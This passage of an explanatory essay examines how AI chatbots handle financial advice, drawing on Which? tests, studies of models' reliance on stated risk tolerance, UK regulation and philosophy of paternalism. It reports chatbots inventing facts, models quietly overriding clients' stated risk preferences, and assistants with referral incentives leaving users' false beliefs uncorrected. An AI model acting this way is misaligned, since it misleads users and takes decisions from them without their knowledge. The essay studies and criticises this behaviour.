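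A tool's overall score was a poor guide to whether it caught the mistaken allowance in the question. Which? gave Meta AI the lowest score of the six tools, 55%, although it corrected the allowance. Copilot scored 68% and ChatGPT 64%, but both missed the mistake.

This evidence is limited, though, because Which? reviewed only 228 answers, which works out at one per question from each tool (Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, appeared for only 28 of the 40 questions). Chatbots often give different answers to the same question, so ChatGPT might have caught the error on a second try. Which? didn't list the model versions, but OpenAI said in its reply that GPT-5 was its default model at the time.

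### The 2026 follow-up

In 2026, Which? tested the free versions of five tools on 15 common personal finance questions. Gemini came top with 68%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity tied for last with 60%. The questions and marking differed from those in the first test, so the scores don't show whether the tools improved.

The question asking for tips on paying off debt was among the three answered best, which is mildly encouraging for Ana. The answers about investing were weaker. Many were written for Americans, and several left out basic points that Ben and Cara both need to hear, such as the risks of investing and the advice to hold shares for at least five years.

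Which? also asked the tools how much it could borrow for a mortgage, to test whether they would ask for missing information. ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked for the user's salary and deposit, while the two Google tools at first asked only for the salary. This doesn't show that an assistant would ask Ben how likely he thinks he is to succeed, because it can write him a trading schedule without that information, whereas it needs figures such as salary to work out how much someone can borrow.

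The article gives no test date or model versions and doesn't mention a repeat of the ISA question, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT and Copilot would now catch the mistake. OpenAI replied that its own tests with web search switched on produced different results, and it pointed to newer models, including GPT-5.5. Google objected that 15 questions are too few to be representative. That is a fair criticism of the rankings, but inventing a savings account, as ChatGPT did in this test, is a serious mistake however many other questions an assistant gets right.

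### From planted facts to mistaken strategies

The ISA question is in one way easier to correct than Ben's request, because the user states the false figure and the assistant can check it on a government website. With Ben, the assistant has to infer from his plan that he believes most day traders earn a living, and the evidence against that belief takes more than one number to explain. But warnings about day trading are common online, so a model may have learned them better than the details of British tax.

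Which? describes no requests for help with a plan like Ben's or Cara's. The debt question is closest to Ana's plan, but someone who asks for tips hasn't yet chosen an expensive order of repayment. We therefore can't tell from the two tests how often assistants would correct any of the three plans.

A better test would send each request many times, changing one detail. In one version, Ana asks for a schedule that clears the loan first. In another, she adds that she knows this costs $880 more and wants her brother's name off the loan. A good assistant should mention the cost in the first case and just write the schedule in the second. If the test used only the first version, an assistant that mentioned the cost to everyone would get full marks.

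### Which facts decide the portfolio

In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) studied the second kind of failure. They invented 1,000 clients with different ages, incomes, savings, debts and family circumstances. Each client also had one of four stated levels of risk tolerance, from conservative to aggressive. They varied these characteristics almost independently, so older clients, for example, were no richer on average than younger ones. They then asked four OpenAI models to divide each client's money among 20 products, including savings accounts, bonds, index funds and cryptocurrency.

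To find out which characteristics mattered, Ross and Lo trained a simpler statistical model, called a surrogate, to predict each AI model's allocations from the clients' profiles. The surrogate shows how much each characteristic contributes to the prediction. They expressed these contributions as shares, s₁ to sₖ, that add up to 1, and then calculated the feature concentration:

FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

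If ten characteristics mattered equally, each share would be 0.1 and FC would be 10 × 0.1², or 0.1. If one characteristic carried 90% of the weight and another carried the rest, FC would be 0.82. FC reaches 1 when only one characteristic matters.

For the proportion that GPT-4o put in shares, FC was 0.78, almost entirely because stated risk tolerance carried 88.2% of the weight. Ross and Lo call this heuristic collapse, meaning that the model reduces a decision with many relevant factors to one or two of them. High concentration means little unless the surrogate predicts the allocations well, and here it explained about 88% of the differences between clients.

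Ross and Lo report that stated risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the weight in most models, but their detailed results match this range for only two of the four, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Nano. The weight was lower in the other two.

| Model | Weight of stated risk tolerance: shares | Shares, with web search | Bonds | Bonds, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
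| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% | 57.6% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% | 38.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% | 51.9% | 43.1% |

### Is it wrong to follow the client's answer?

These models largely built the portfolio around the client's stated attitude to risk rather than overriding it. Clients' characteristics explained about 88% of the differences in how much they held in shares for GPT-4o, compared with only about 12% for the Canadian advisers discussed earlier. The gap is very large, although the comparison is rough because the Canadian clients were real people with complicated lives and many different advisers.

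What the models did also has a respectable basis in theory. In Merton's formula, mentioned in the discussion of market timing, risk aversion is the only fact about the investor that affects the proportion to hold in shares. An assistant that followed the formula exactly would have an FC of 1. Ross and Lo cite a 2025 study by Fieberg and colleagues, who tested 32 models on 64 investor profiles, found a similar reliance on stated risk tolerance, and considered it broadly appropriate.

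Ross and Lo disagree for two reasons. People's answers about risk are unreliable, partly because they change with the market. More importantly, suitability rules require advisers to consider a client's capacity to take risk as well as their willingness, and the simple formula leaves out the client's salary, debts and when they need the money. Suppose Ben calls himself aggressive and an assistant puts 90% of his $30,000 in shares. If shares then fell by 25%, he would lose $6,750, more than two months of living expenses, while he had no salary.

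The results for cash are more mixed. In GPT-4o, stated risk tolerance also carried 82.4% of the weight in deciding how much cash a client should hold, although the need for cash depends mainly on the client's circumstances. In GPT-5.4, the amount of money the client already had readily available carried the most weight, at 29.8%. The criticism that models ignore capacity therefore applies more to GPT-4o than to GPT-5.4.

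Ross and Lo don't claim to know the correct portfolio for any client, so their results can't show how many clients got bad advice. They also didn't give clients any beliefs about strategy, so a model could follow a client's risk tolerance perfectly in this experiment and still fail to tell Ben that day trading is a poor way to earn a salary.

The experiment also gave models no way to help someone like Ana. Some clients had large debts, but all 20 products were for saving or investing, and the allocations had to add up to 100%. A model could mention debt in its explanation, but it couldn't put any money towards a credit card.

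### What web search changed

Ross and Lo repeated the experiment with web search. The model never searched when search was merely available, and it searched for only 0.7% of clients when encouraged to, so they had to require it. This bears on OpenAI's reply to Which?, because even if search improves answers, users may not benefit when the assistant decides whether to use it. However, the consumer version of ChatGPT may search more readily than the model in the experiment.

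Search helped in some ways. With it, all four models spread clients' money over more products, and the weight of risk tolerance in GPT-4o's cash decisions fell from 82.4% to 42.1%. In decisions about shares, that weight fell in three models but rose in GPT-5.4 Mini.

The paper's figures for GPT-4o don't fully agree. Ross and Lo report that search raised the model's concentration for shares by 16%, which would take FC to about 0.90. But if the largest proportion is 80.8%, FC can be at most 0.808² + 0.192², or about 0.69. It is safer to conclude that GPT-4o still relied mainly on the risk answer than to say exactly how much search changed.

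Search also led the three GPT-5.4 models to give different clients more similar portfolios. The similarity score runs from 0, when two portfolios have nothing in common, to 1, when they are identical. For example, if one client has 60% in an index fund and 40% in bonds, and another has the reverse, they share 40% in each, for a total overlap of 0.8. The larger holding in each adds up to 1.2, so the score is 0.8 / 1.2, or 0.67. The average score for these models was between 0.33 and 0.38 without search and about 0.42 or 0.43 with it.

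Ross and Lo treat this as a loss of personalization. It may be, but two clients who differ only in education level probably should get the same portfolio. If search led the models to recommend the same few cheap index funds to everyone, that could even be an improvement.

Search improved GPT-5.4's explanations more clearly than its decisions. Two other AI models compared its explanations with and without search. They mostly rated the ones with search as better or the two as equal, and described those with search as engaging more with details such as debt and the need for ready cash. But stated risk tolerance still carried 51.1% of the weight in GPT-5.4's allocation to shares with search, down from 55.3% without it. If an assistant's reply to Ben mentions his rent, that doesn't prove his rent affected the recommendation. He could check by asking what it would recommend if he still had his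 salary.

### When the user doesn't state a risk preference

Every client in Ross and Lo's experiment had a stated risk tolerance. Ana, Ben and Cara don't fill in a form before they ask for help, and Cara doesn't say how much risk she wants. So the assistant has to ask her, guess from what it knows about her, or assume a level of risk that it treats as normal.

Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, looked for a default attitude to risk in three models. They asked each model 100 times to imagine being an individual investor and answer a seven-question form from the broker Charles Schwab. GPT-4o scored as moderately aggressive, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 scored as moderate. Gemini gave the same answers every time, but GPT-4o's answers varied a good deal. The models date from 2024, so the scores may not describe today's assistants.

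The researchers then added a single fact about the investor. The table gives the average risk score for some of these descriptions. A higher score means more willingness to take risk.

| Description of the investor | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No details | 24.7 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| Risk-averse | 11.4 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| Risk-seeking | 39.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 |
| Below-average wealth | 13.2 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
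| Above-average wealth | 29.6 | 31.0 | 30.8 |
| No investing experience | 9.6 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

When an investor stated an attitude to risk, the models adjusted in the right direction, as they did for Ross and Lo. But Gemini and Llama gave an investor with below-average wealth a lower score than one who was explicitly risk-averse. Both seem to have treated low wealth as a sign of risk aversion, which confuses the ability to take risks with the willingness to take them.

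Part of the effect comes from the form. Its "risk tolerance" score includes questions about investment knowledge and which investments the person has owned, so a beginner scores low even if they are willing to take risks. But in all three models, wealth also changed the answer to the direct question about willingness to take risk.

If an assistant knows only that Ben has $30,000, it might assume he dislikes risk. That would be wrong about Ben, though it's not an absurd guess about a stranger. Ross and Lo's results suggest that the guess would matter less once he said he was willing to lose half his savings. Cho and colleagues didn't combine wealth with a stated attitude, so their results can't confirm this. The models also answered as if they were the investor, rather than advising one.

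Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, found a similar default in six small open models. They gave the models a 13-question scale that financial planners often use. One question offers a choice between $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 and a 5% chance of $100,000. With neutral instructions, all six models scored as average risk-takers. Instructions to be aggressive or cautious moved every score in the expected direction, though by very different amounts.

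Wang and colleagues also had the models choose between pairs of lotteries, then looked for a utility function that would predict the choices. The best one predicted 94% of one Llama model's choices but only 60% of a DeepSeek model's, which is not much better than chance. The DeepSeek model may have had no consistent attitude to risk, even though its questionnaire score was average.

They concluded that instructions in a prompt can make a model more or less cautious but can't set its attitude precisely, and that further training works better. An assistant that stores a note such as "Cara is fairly cautious" may therefore become more cautious, but by the wrong amount. That matters when the choice is between 75% and 87% in shares. Showing Cara what she could lose under each plan would be safer than relying on the assistant's own idea of "fairly cautious."

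### Britain's regulator and general-purpose chatbots

In Britain, the rules that the FCA applies to human advisers and robo-advisers do not cover advice from general-purpose chatbots. In July 2026, Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, published a review commissioned by the FCA's board on how AI could change retail finance by 2030. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) recommends that the FCA examine, within three to six months, how people use general-purpose chatbots for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and when a conversation moves from information to advice. The FCA could then clarify its guidance, ask the government to change what the FCA regulates, or leave things as they are.

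The inclusion of debt matters for Ana because investment law hardly covers her request. The Review points out that the line between advice and guidance is as unclear for debt as it is for investments.

The Review draws on an April 2026 survey of 5,026 people with bank accounts. Of those surveyed, 26% agreed that tools such as ChatGPT provide *reliable* financial information or advice, and 36% disagreed. Among people who already used AI for their finances, 57% agreed. Press accounts disagree about this finding. The News International's *UK regulator may bring ChatGPT, Claude under its rules* reports that more than a quarter of consumers believe general-purpose chatbots "provide financial advice," which leaves out that the finding is about trust.

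Only 40% of those surveyed knew they would have no formal route to compensation if a general-purpose chatbot's financial advice went wrong. The others didn't know or thought some protection existed.

The Review's focus groups suggest that people want help without giving up control. One participant said, "I don't mind suggestions… but at the end of the day, it's my decision." A means-end correction is meant to offer roughly that, but people who say this in a focus group may not notice when an assistant has quietly made part of the decision.

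Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, gave the regulator's response on October 19 in a speech entitled *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*. The FCA is including six of the Review's seven recommendations in its current work. According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), it will extend its existing work rather than build the public-interest AI tool that the Review proposed to help people manage money.

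Rusu asked the companies behind general-purpose chatbots to add "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" to financial information and advice. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) notes that the FCA set no deadline. The FCA thinks its rules would probably cover a tool built specifically to give financial advice, but that they do not cover ChatGPT and its rivals. Rusu said the aim was to make "the existing boundary clearer" rather than simply to extend the FCA's remit, according to COVER's *AI blurring the line between regulated and unregulated financial advice*. Three days later, the FCA's head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, confirmed it would not push to change the law, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

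The FCA also published examples of good and poor practice in using AI, but these are for the firms it already regulates. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that the examples create no new obligations even for those firms.

A disclaimer could correct the mistaken belief that AI-generated financial information is regulated. In an FCA survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were considering them, about 80% of the less experienced investors had used AI to help with investing, and EconoTimes reports that 44% of younger respondents held this belief. But Ben would learn from a disclaimer only that he can't expect compensation for bad advice, not how many day traders lose money. He could agree that ChatGPT isn't a licensed adviser and still use the trading plan it wrote.

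How chatbots make money could also affect whether they correct Ben. The Review expects some of them to earn money from referral fees and paid placement. Which? has already seen small signs of this kind of problem. In its first test, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to expensive tax-refund companies alongside the free government service. In its second, Copilot showed a sponsored link to a firm that buys homes quickly for cash. An assistant that earned a fee each time a user opened a brokerage account would have the same reason to leave Ben's belief alone as the advisers in Boston had to encourage their clients' mistakes.

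If the suitability rules covered personal investment advice from chatbots, they would help with such conflicts of interest and with the neglect of capacity that Ross and Lo found. But they wouldn't require an assistant to ask Ben what he thinks his chances are, just as they don't require human advisers to ask.

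## How a correction can override a risk preference

An assistant can ask Ben what he thinks his chances are, give him the right figures, and still override his attitude to risk when it moves from the facts to a recommendation.

### Four ways it happens

- The assistant recommends an alternative at another level of risk. Someone asks which of two small drug companies' shares to buy, and it suggests a bond fund.
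- It assumes that the user wants the highest expected wealth. A retired teacher plans to pay off her 3% mortgage, and it tells her to buy shares because they will probably earn more.
- It lets capacity settle a question about willingness. A surgeon with $2 million says she hates losing money, and it recommends 90% in shares because she can afford a fall.
- It treats an unusual preference as an error. A 28-year-old wants to keep all his savings in cash, and it assumes he has never heard of inflation.

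Whether the teacher should buy shares or pay off her mortgage depends on her attitude to risk, although the advice to her looks most like plain arithmetic. On the assumptions used for Cara (shares average 7% a year with a volatility of 16%), $100,000 in shares would gain an average of $7,000 a year, while paying off the same amount of mortgage would save the teacher $3,000 a year for certain. But shares would return less than 3% in about 40% of years. She is mistaken only if she thinks that paying off the mortgage earns more on average. The assistant can give her both figures and the 40% chance of doing worse with shares in a given year, then leave the choice to her.

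The 28-year-old is harder to judge, because an unusual preference sometimes comes from a mistake. If his account pays 3% and prices also rise by 3% a year, his cash will buy no more in 30 years than it does today, and he may not have thought of that. Or he may want to buy a flat next spring. His request doesn't show which explanation is right, so the assistant has good reason to ask.

### The same person, asked twice

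An assistant has to know a user's risk preference to respect it. It can ask the user, and Ross and Lo found that some models rely heavily on the answer, but people don't always give the same answer when asked again.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, measured how much this affects the advice. They started with a US government survey that asked the same households in 2007 and 2009 which of four statements best described the financial risk they were willing to take, from none to substantial. In 3,712 households the same person answered both times, and 41% of these people chose a different statement in 2009. The correlation between the two answers was 0.47, where 1 would mean that the first answer predicted the second perfectly and 0 would mean that it didn't help predict the second.

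The 2008 financial crisis happened between the interviews, so some people had probably changed their minds. But the average answer barely changed, and a smaller study with no crisis in between had similar results. In that study, 171 people in Basel and Berlin twice rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10, six months apart. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.57, and 36% of people changed their rating by two points or more.

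Bakshi and colleagues then described 800 of the American households to seven models from five companies, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each description gave the person's age, education, income, net worth and financial assets in 2007, followed by their answer to the risk question. Each model had to reply with the percentage of those assets the person should hold in stocks. It advised each household twice, once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, and nothing else in the description changed.

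The recommended percentage moved by 10 to 16 points on average, depending on the model, including households that gave the same answer both times. Among households that changed their answer, the percentage moved by 24 to 35 points. For someone with $100,000, a change of 30 points shifts $30,000 into or out of stocks. Random variation in the models explains little of this, because repeating an identical prompt moved the advice by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

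The advice was least stable for younger people, moving by about 20 points on average for those under 40 and by 10 points for those aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and their changes also moved the advice more, partly because the models limited older clients' stock holdings whatever those clients said.

### How much to trust one answer

If people's answers were pure noise, an assistant should ignore them, and if they were exact, it should follow them fully. For cases in between, Bakshi and colleagues use a formula from the theory of psychological testing:

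estimated attitude = m + λ × (x − m)

λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

- x is the client's answer.
- m is the answer that other facts about the client, such as age and income, would lead an adviser to expect.
- ρ (rho) is the reliability of the answer, or how much of the variation in people's answers reflects real differences in attitude. The retest correlation of 0.47 serves as the estimate.
- R² is how much of the variation the other facts predict, here 0.21.

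Attitude accounts for 47% of the variation in answers, and noise accounts for the other 53%. The facts predict 21% of the variation, so 26% reflects attitude that the facts don't predict. When a client's answer differs from what the facts predict, about a third of the difference therefore reflects the client's attitude (0.26 / (0.26 + 0.53) = 0.33).

Suppose the four statements run from 1, for no risk, to 4, for substantial risk. Cara's circumstances predict a 2, but she answers 3. The formula gives an estimate of 2.33 for her attitude. An adviser who would change her shareholding by 24 percentage points for a difference of one level should therefore change it by only about 8. If she answers 2 next time, the estimate falls to 2.

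Judged this way, the seven models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as the answer's reliability justified. This result is less certain than the swings themselves because it depends on an assumption that Bakshi and colleagues can't verify. They told the models that the answers were very reliable and assumed the resulting advice showed how each model thought attitude should affect a portfolio. The excess also shrinks if the answers' reliability is above 0.47. At 0.8, which is higher than in any retest of a single question that Bakshi and colleagues know of, six models still moved 1.3 to 1.5 times as far as they should have, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 roughly matched the formula.

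The formula reduces the average error across many clients by pulling each one's answer towards what people in similar circumstances say. It works badly for a client whose attitude really is unusual. Suppose Ben's circumstances predict a 2 and he answers 4. The formula puts him at 2.66. If he meant what he said, the adviser has treated about two-thirds of the gap between his answer and the prediction as a mistake.

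### Warning the model or asking the client

Bakshi and colleagues added a line to the prompt for 200 of the households, warning that answers to the risk question were not very reliable and that about four in ten people choose differently a couple of years later. The average swing fell by 4 to 9 points for six of the seven models.

The warning also changed the advice. For clients who said they were unwilling to take any financial risk, the average recommended share in stocks rose from 4% to 22%. For clients who chose the two riskiest statements, it fell by 6 to 8 percentage points. The models moved everyone towards an ordinary middle portfolio and gave more weight to the client's age.

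For someone with $50,000 who refuses all risk, the change means holding $11,000 in stocks instead of $2,000. If stocks then fell by 25%, they would lose $2,750 instead of $500. Bakshi and colleagues point out that the change overrides the client's preference if their caution is real, but corrects the advice if their answer was noise. An adviser can't tell which is true from a single answer.

They therefore tested a clarifying question on the same 200 households. They gave the model the client's earlier answer and a new one that was one level away. The adviser asked which statement now described the client and, if it differed from the earlier one, whether the client had changed their mind, misunderstood the question or was unsure. In one version, the client replied that they had misunderstood and the earlier answer still held. In another, the client said the change was deliberate. The table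 gives the average change in the recommended percentage, compared with the advice for a client whose answer had stayed the same.

| What the model had to go on | Client had misunderstood | Client had changed their mind |
|---|---|---|
| The new answer | 33.5 points | 33.2 points |
| The new answer and the warning | 17.8 points | 17.5 points |
| The new answer and the client's explanation | 1.9 points | 36.8 points |

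The warning roughly halved both figures because it gave the model no way to tell the two kinds of client apart. The question removed nearly all of the unwanted change for clients who had misunderstood, and clients who had changed their minds still got different advice.

The study tested something close to a best case. The researchers scripted unambiguous replies for the clients, whereas a real client might say, "I'm not sure, maybe a bit of both." They also supplied the question, so the test doesn't show whether an assistant would ask it unprompted. Putting the question and reply into a single prompt worked almost as well, which suggests that the information mattered more than the conversation. The study recorded only recommendations, so it can't show whether clients would have ended up richer or more satisfied with their portfolios.

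The question also requires an earlier answer for comparison, and Cara has never given one. But the same approach could work for her, since an assistant can ask about a puzzling request before deciding that it is a mistake.

### Is there a true preference underneath?

The reliability formula treats each answer as a true attitude plus some noise. Economists disagree about whether people always have true preferences of this kind. If people don't, an assistant can't justify changing a user's choice by saying it knows what the user really wants.

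Le Grand and New make the case for correcting means in *Government Paternalism*. They argue that people often suffer from "reasoning failure," an inability to achieve the ends they have set themselves. Experiments can show that someone has chosen a poor means to an end. Ends are a matter of values, so evidence can't refute them in the same way. An outsider may therefore have good grounds for correcting people's means, but not their ends. Correcting people's means may reduce their autonomy, but Le Grand and New think an improvement in well-being can outweigh this. They are writing about governments, which can tax and prohibit things as well as give advice.

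*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticizes a method that many economists use to identify such mistakes. They work out what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control, and treat that as the person's true preference. This assumes that the person would have a definite preference once the errors were gone.

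To show why this might be false, they imagine a man called Joe in a cafeteria, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. Someone with Joe's tastes but flawless reasoning, memory and self-control would know exactly how the fruit would benefit his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If that knowledge doesn't settle which is better, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking whichever is in front, as Joe does. Removing Joe's errors therefore needn't reveal a fixed preference between cake and fruit.

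They apply the same criticism to risk. The health economics researchers Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker considered a doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's earlier answers to questions about gambles. The answers may not fit expected utility theory, for instance because the patient overweights or underweights some probabilities. The researchers proposed estimating this weighting and removing it as a bias.

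Infante and colleagues ask what the patient got wrong. People who make the Allais choices know the probabilities, since the question states them. They may give a 1% chance more weight than expected utility theory allows, but they have no false belief about how likely the outcome is.

An assistant could do the same with the cautious person from the section on dominance, who values a 50% chance of $220 at $55. If the assistant replaced their risk function with r(p) = p, it would value the gamble at $110 and recommend it over a certain $100. The assistant would have changed its recommendation without finding any mistake in the person's beliefs.

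Still, Infante and colleagues accept that some corrections are uncontroversial. Energy companies sell the same electricity at different prices, and customers don't always find the cheapest tariff. It is reasonable to assume they would rather pay less. Ana's case is similar, so the assistant can mention the $880 without a theory of her deepest preferences.

Defenders of the idea of true preferences have a partial answer to the cafeteria example. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* distinguishes between people's actual preferences, those they would have if informed, and those they would have under ideal conditions. It defends the informed version against critics including Infante and colleagues. This standard fits Ben's case fairly well, because the assistant can tell him how many day traders lose money and see what he says, without having to imagine a flawless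 version of him.

But his response may depend on how the assistant words the figures. "97% of them lost money" and "3% of them made money" describe the same result, but the first draws attention to the losers and the second to the winners. If Ben would quit after hearing the first and carry on after hearing the second, there may be no fact about which choice he truly prefers. The assistant can reduce the problem by giving both figures, though it still has to put one first.

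The philosopher Daniel Hausman, one of the writers Infante and colleagues criticize, is wary of nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented. He and Brynn Welch argued that rational persuasion leaves people in control of their decisions in a way that exploiting their mental shortcuts doesn't. Infante and colleagues object that this picture of control also relies on an imaginary reasoner inside the person. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), their reply to his comments on the paper, they acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack.

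An assistant can follow the practical distinction without settling that dispute. If it tells Cara that a mix of shares and cash would reduce her losses in a crash, she has a reason she can accept or reject. If it lists the mix first because people tend to pick the first item, it is trying to influence her choice without giving her a reason.

If evidence of mistakes justifies correcting people's means, it might also seem to justify correcting some of their goals, since people can choose goals they would drop if they had more information or experience. Ben might discover after three months at home that he misses his colleagues more than he disliked his boss. The assistant can give him evidence about his goal as well as his means. It could suggest that he take two weeks off to see how he likes working alone, which would test the goal without replacing it.

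Le Grand has since responded to several objections in *Some challenges to the new paternalism*, including that governments also make errors, which may harm people as much as the reasoning failures the governments were trying to fix. AI assistants face the same objection. In the first Which? test, two of the chatbots accepted a tax allowance that was £5,000 too high, so a user who defers to an assistant may exchange one mistake for another. This is a good reason for the assistant to say where its figures come from and to let the user make the final decision.

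Infante and colleagues' argument is strongest against an assistant that works out what users "really" want and acts on it without asking, and much weaker against one that supplies a missing fact. The models that moved cautious clients from 4% to 22% were closer to the first kind, because they acted on a guess about the client without showing it to them.

### What to assume when the preference is unknown

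An assistant often has to respond before it knows the user's attitude to risk. Buchak proposes that someone choosing for another person should follow that person's attitude if they know it, and otherwise adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.

Buchak's example is an acquaintance with a sore shoulder, who is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure the pain of a spasm but make a pulled muscle much worse. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly help a pulled muscle. He might reasonably choose either for himself, but she thinks you should give him ice, because you can't expose him to a risk he might not have taken. If a pulled muscle were very unlikely, though, you should use heat.

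She contrasts this with buying him an ice cream without knowing whether he likes chocolate or vanilla. Neither flavor is a natural default, so you might go by what most people like. In the shoulder case, learning that most people would risk the heat wouldn't be enough to justify using it, because he might be one of those who wouldn't take that risk. In her view, a reasonable person could complain that you had been too bold for them, but not that you had been too cautious, as long as your caution was reasonable.

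Thoma (2022), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, objects that Buchak's original argument doesn't explain this asymmetry. Buchak later suggested treating a person's possible futures somewhat like different people, with special concern for the one who ends up worst off. Thoma replies that if this justifies caution when we don't know the person's attitude to risk, it isn't clear why it wouldn't also justify caution when we do. Yet Buchak wants us to follow the person's own attitude when we know it.

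The asymmetry looks especially weak for long-term savings. On the assumptions used for Cara, $10,000 in cash would grow to about $18,000 in 20 years, while the average result from shares would be nearly $39,000. A user could reasonably complain about the difference if her assistant had assumed, without telling her, that she wanted no risk, even though no single year had gone badly. The cautious default makes more sense for someone like Ben, who might be unable to pay the rent after a bad result.

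Hecht (2021) argues in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices* that choosing the riskier option for someone else is sometimes permissible, even if it has a lower expected utility. According to Thoma, Hecht has in mind cases where the gamble offers a chance of lifting a person to a minimally decent life. This might apply to someone facing eviction if only an unlikely win could keep them housed. Ben dislikes his job, but it pays his rent, so the argument doesn't support gambling on his behalf.

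Thoma also questions whether we have to follow another person's risk attitude even when we know it. Suppose one treatment is certain to shorten a patient's life by two years, while another has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years. The second loses fewer years on average, 1.8, but a cautious patient might prefer the first. Suppose a doctor chooses the second for her and it turns out well. If her caution was only her way of pursuing a long life, as it would be on Buchak's theory, she got everything she wanted. If she valued the safety itself, as Stefánsson and Bradley's theory allows, the doctor deprived her of that safety despite the good result.

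Thoma therefore thinks the second theory clearly supports deferring to people, but is unsure whether the first does. Even on the first theory, respect for autonomy might require us to pursue people's ends in the way they would. But this is uncertain too, because a cautious person might be happy for someone acting for them to take more risks.

This dispute matters less when an assistant only gives advice, because the user can still decide. It would matter more if the assistant could place trades on its own. Clatterbuck and colleagues give reasons for matching such an agent to the user's attitude to risk. A matched agent does what the user wants more accurately, and users may trust it more and be happier with it. But some users have reckless attitudes that lead to harm, and an agent with a different attitude might get better results.

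They also note that developers have their own reasons to limit what their agents do. A company that fears lawsuits, for example, might make its assistant cautious. If so, it should tell users, who may otherwise mistake the caution for an assessment of their needs.

A user who proposes a plan gives at least weak evidence of accepting its level of risk. As a simpler default, the assistant can look for a better plan at about the same level, ask whether that level is right, and adjust. The plan is unreliable evidence when the user has misjudged the risk, so the assistant should correct the user's estimate of the odds before drawing any conclusion from the plan.

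### A procedure for Ana, Ben and Cara

The replies suggested in earlier sections follow roughly the same procedure:

1. Correct the fact that the plan depends on.
2. Offer an alternative that serves the goal better at about the risk the user accepted.
3. If the alternative carries more or less risk, say so.
4. If the user's goal or attitude is still unclear, ask.
5. Help with whatever the user then chooses.

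The first reply may include all five, but what the user says next can change how each of them applies.

Ana has read that paying the loan first costs $880 more. She writes back, "I know, but my brother co-signed the loan and I want him off it by Christmas." The first step is finished, and repeating the $880 would suggest that her reason didn't count. The assistant can now check whether her schedule meets the new goal. It pays off the loan in month 13, so if Christmas is six months away, she will miss it. Paying the lender $400 a month for six months would still leave $2,722. She would need that much extra by then, or she could ask whether the lender would release her brother sooner.

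If she switches to the card-first schedule, the assistant should mention any risk this adds. If her car secures the loan, for example, it would remain at risk for extra months.

Ben's case makes the second step difficult because he misjudged the risk of his plan. He believed he had a one-in-twenty chance of losing half his savings, but the real chance was closer to one in two. An alternative that matched the real figure would expose him to a risk he never agreed to. The assistant should start from the risk he thought he was taking and tell him that his plan was much riskier than that.

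A one-in-twenty chance of losing half an investment's value in a year is a lot of risk. If returns average 7% and follow a bell curve, an investment needs a volatility of about 35% to be that risky. At the 16% assumed for shares as a whole, the chance is about one in 5,000. The bell curve understates the chance of a crash, but an index fund would still be far more cautious than what Ben had in mind, and the assistant should say so if it suggests one.

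Suppose he replies, "Fine, the odds are terrible. I still want to try, and I'll stop when I've lost $15,000." His willingness is now based on the right odds, so the assistant can help. It should point out how soon he might have to stop. With five round trips a day, the spread costs him about 4.2% of his money each month. If he otherwise breaks even and withdraws $3,000 a month to live on, his savings will fall below $15,000 in the fourth month. He could write down his loss limit now, set a date for starting to look for work, and ask his employer about unpaid leave before he resigns.

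Ben might instead reply that he has found a trader online who wins 90% of the time. That is a new belief about the odds, so the assistant should go back to the first step and ask for the trader's full record after costs. Treating this belief as a preference would be as much a mistake as arguing with his decision to accept a loss.

Cara has heard about the 75/25 mix, and the assistant has asked whether she fears a fall or expects shares to do worse than cash. If she answers, "They'll crash this winter," the assistant can discuss the evidence for that forecast. If she answers, "I couldn't stand losing more than 10% in a year," she has given it a limit to work with.

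Suppose she wants a bad year for shares, with a loss of 25%, to cost her no more than 10% overall. If cash pays 3% and *s* is the proportion she holds in shares:

25 × s − 3 × (1 − s) = 10

This gives *s* = 13/28, or about 46%. Her expected return falls from 6% with the 75/25 mix to about 4.9%. On $100,000, she gives up roughly $1,100 a year on average to limit that loss. The assistant should also tell her that shares can fall by more than 25%. If they fell by 40%, this portfolio would lose about 17%.

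She may think the limit is worth $1,100 a year, or may decide that she can stand a larger loss. If she isn't sure, the assistant can let her compare the results at 46%, 60% and 75% in shares.
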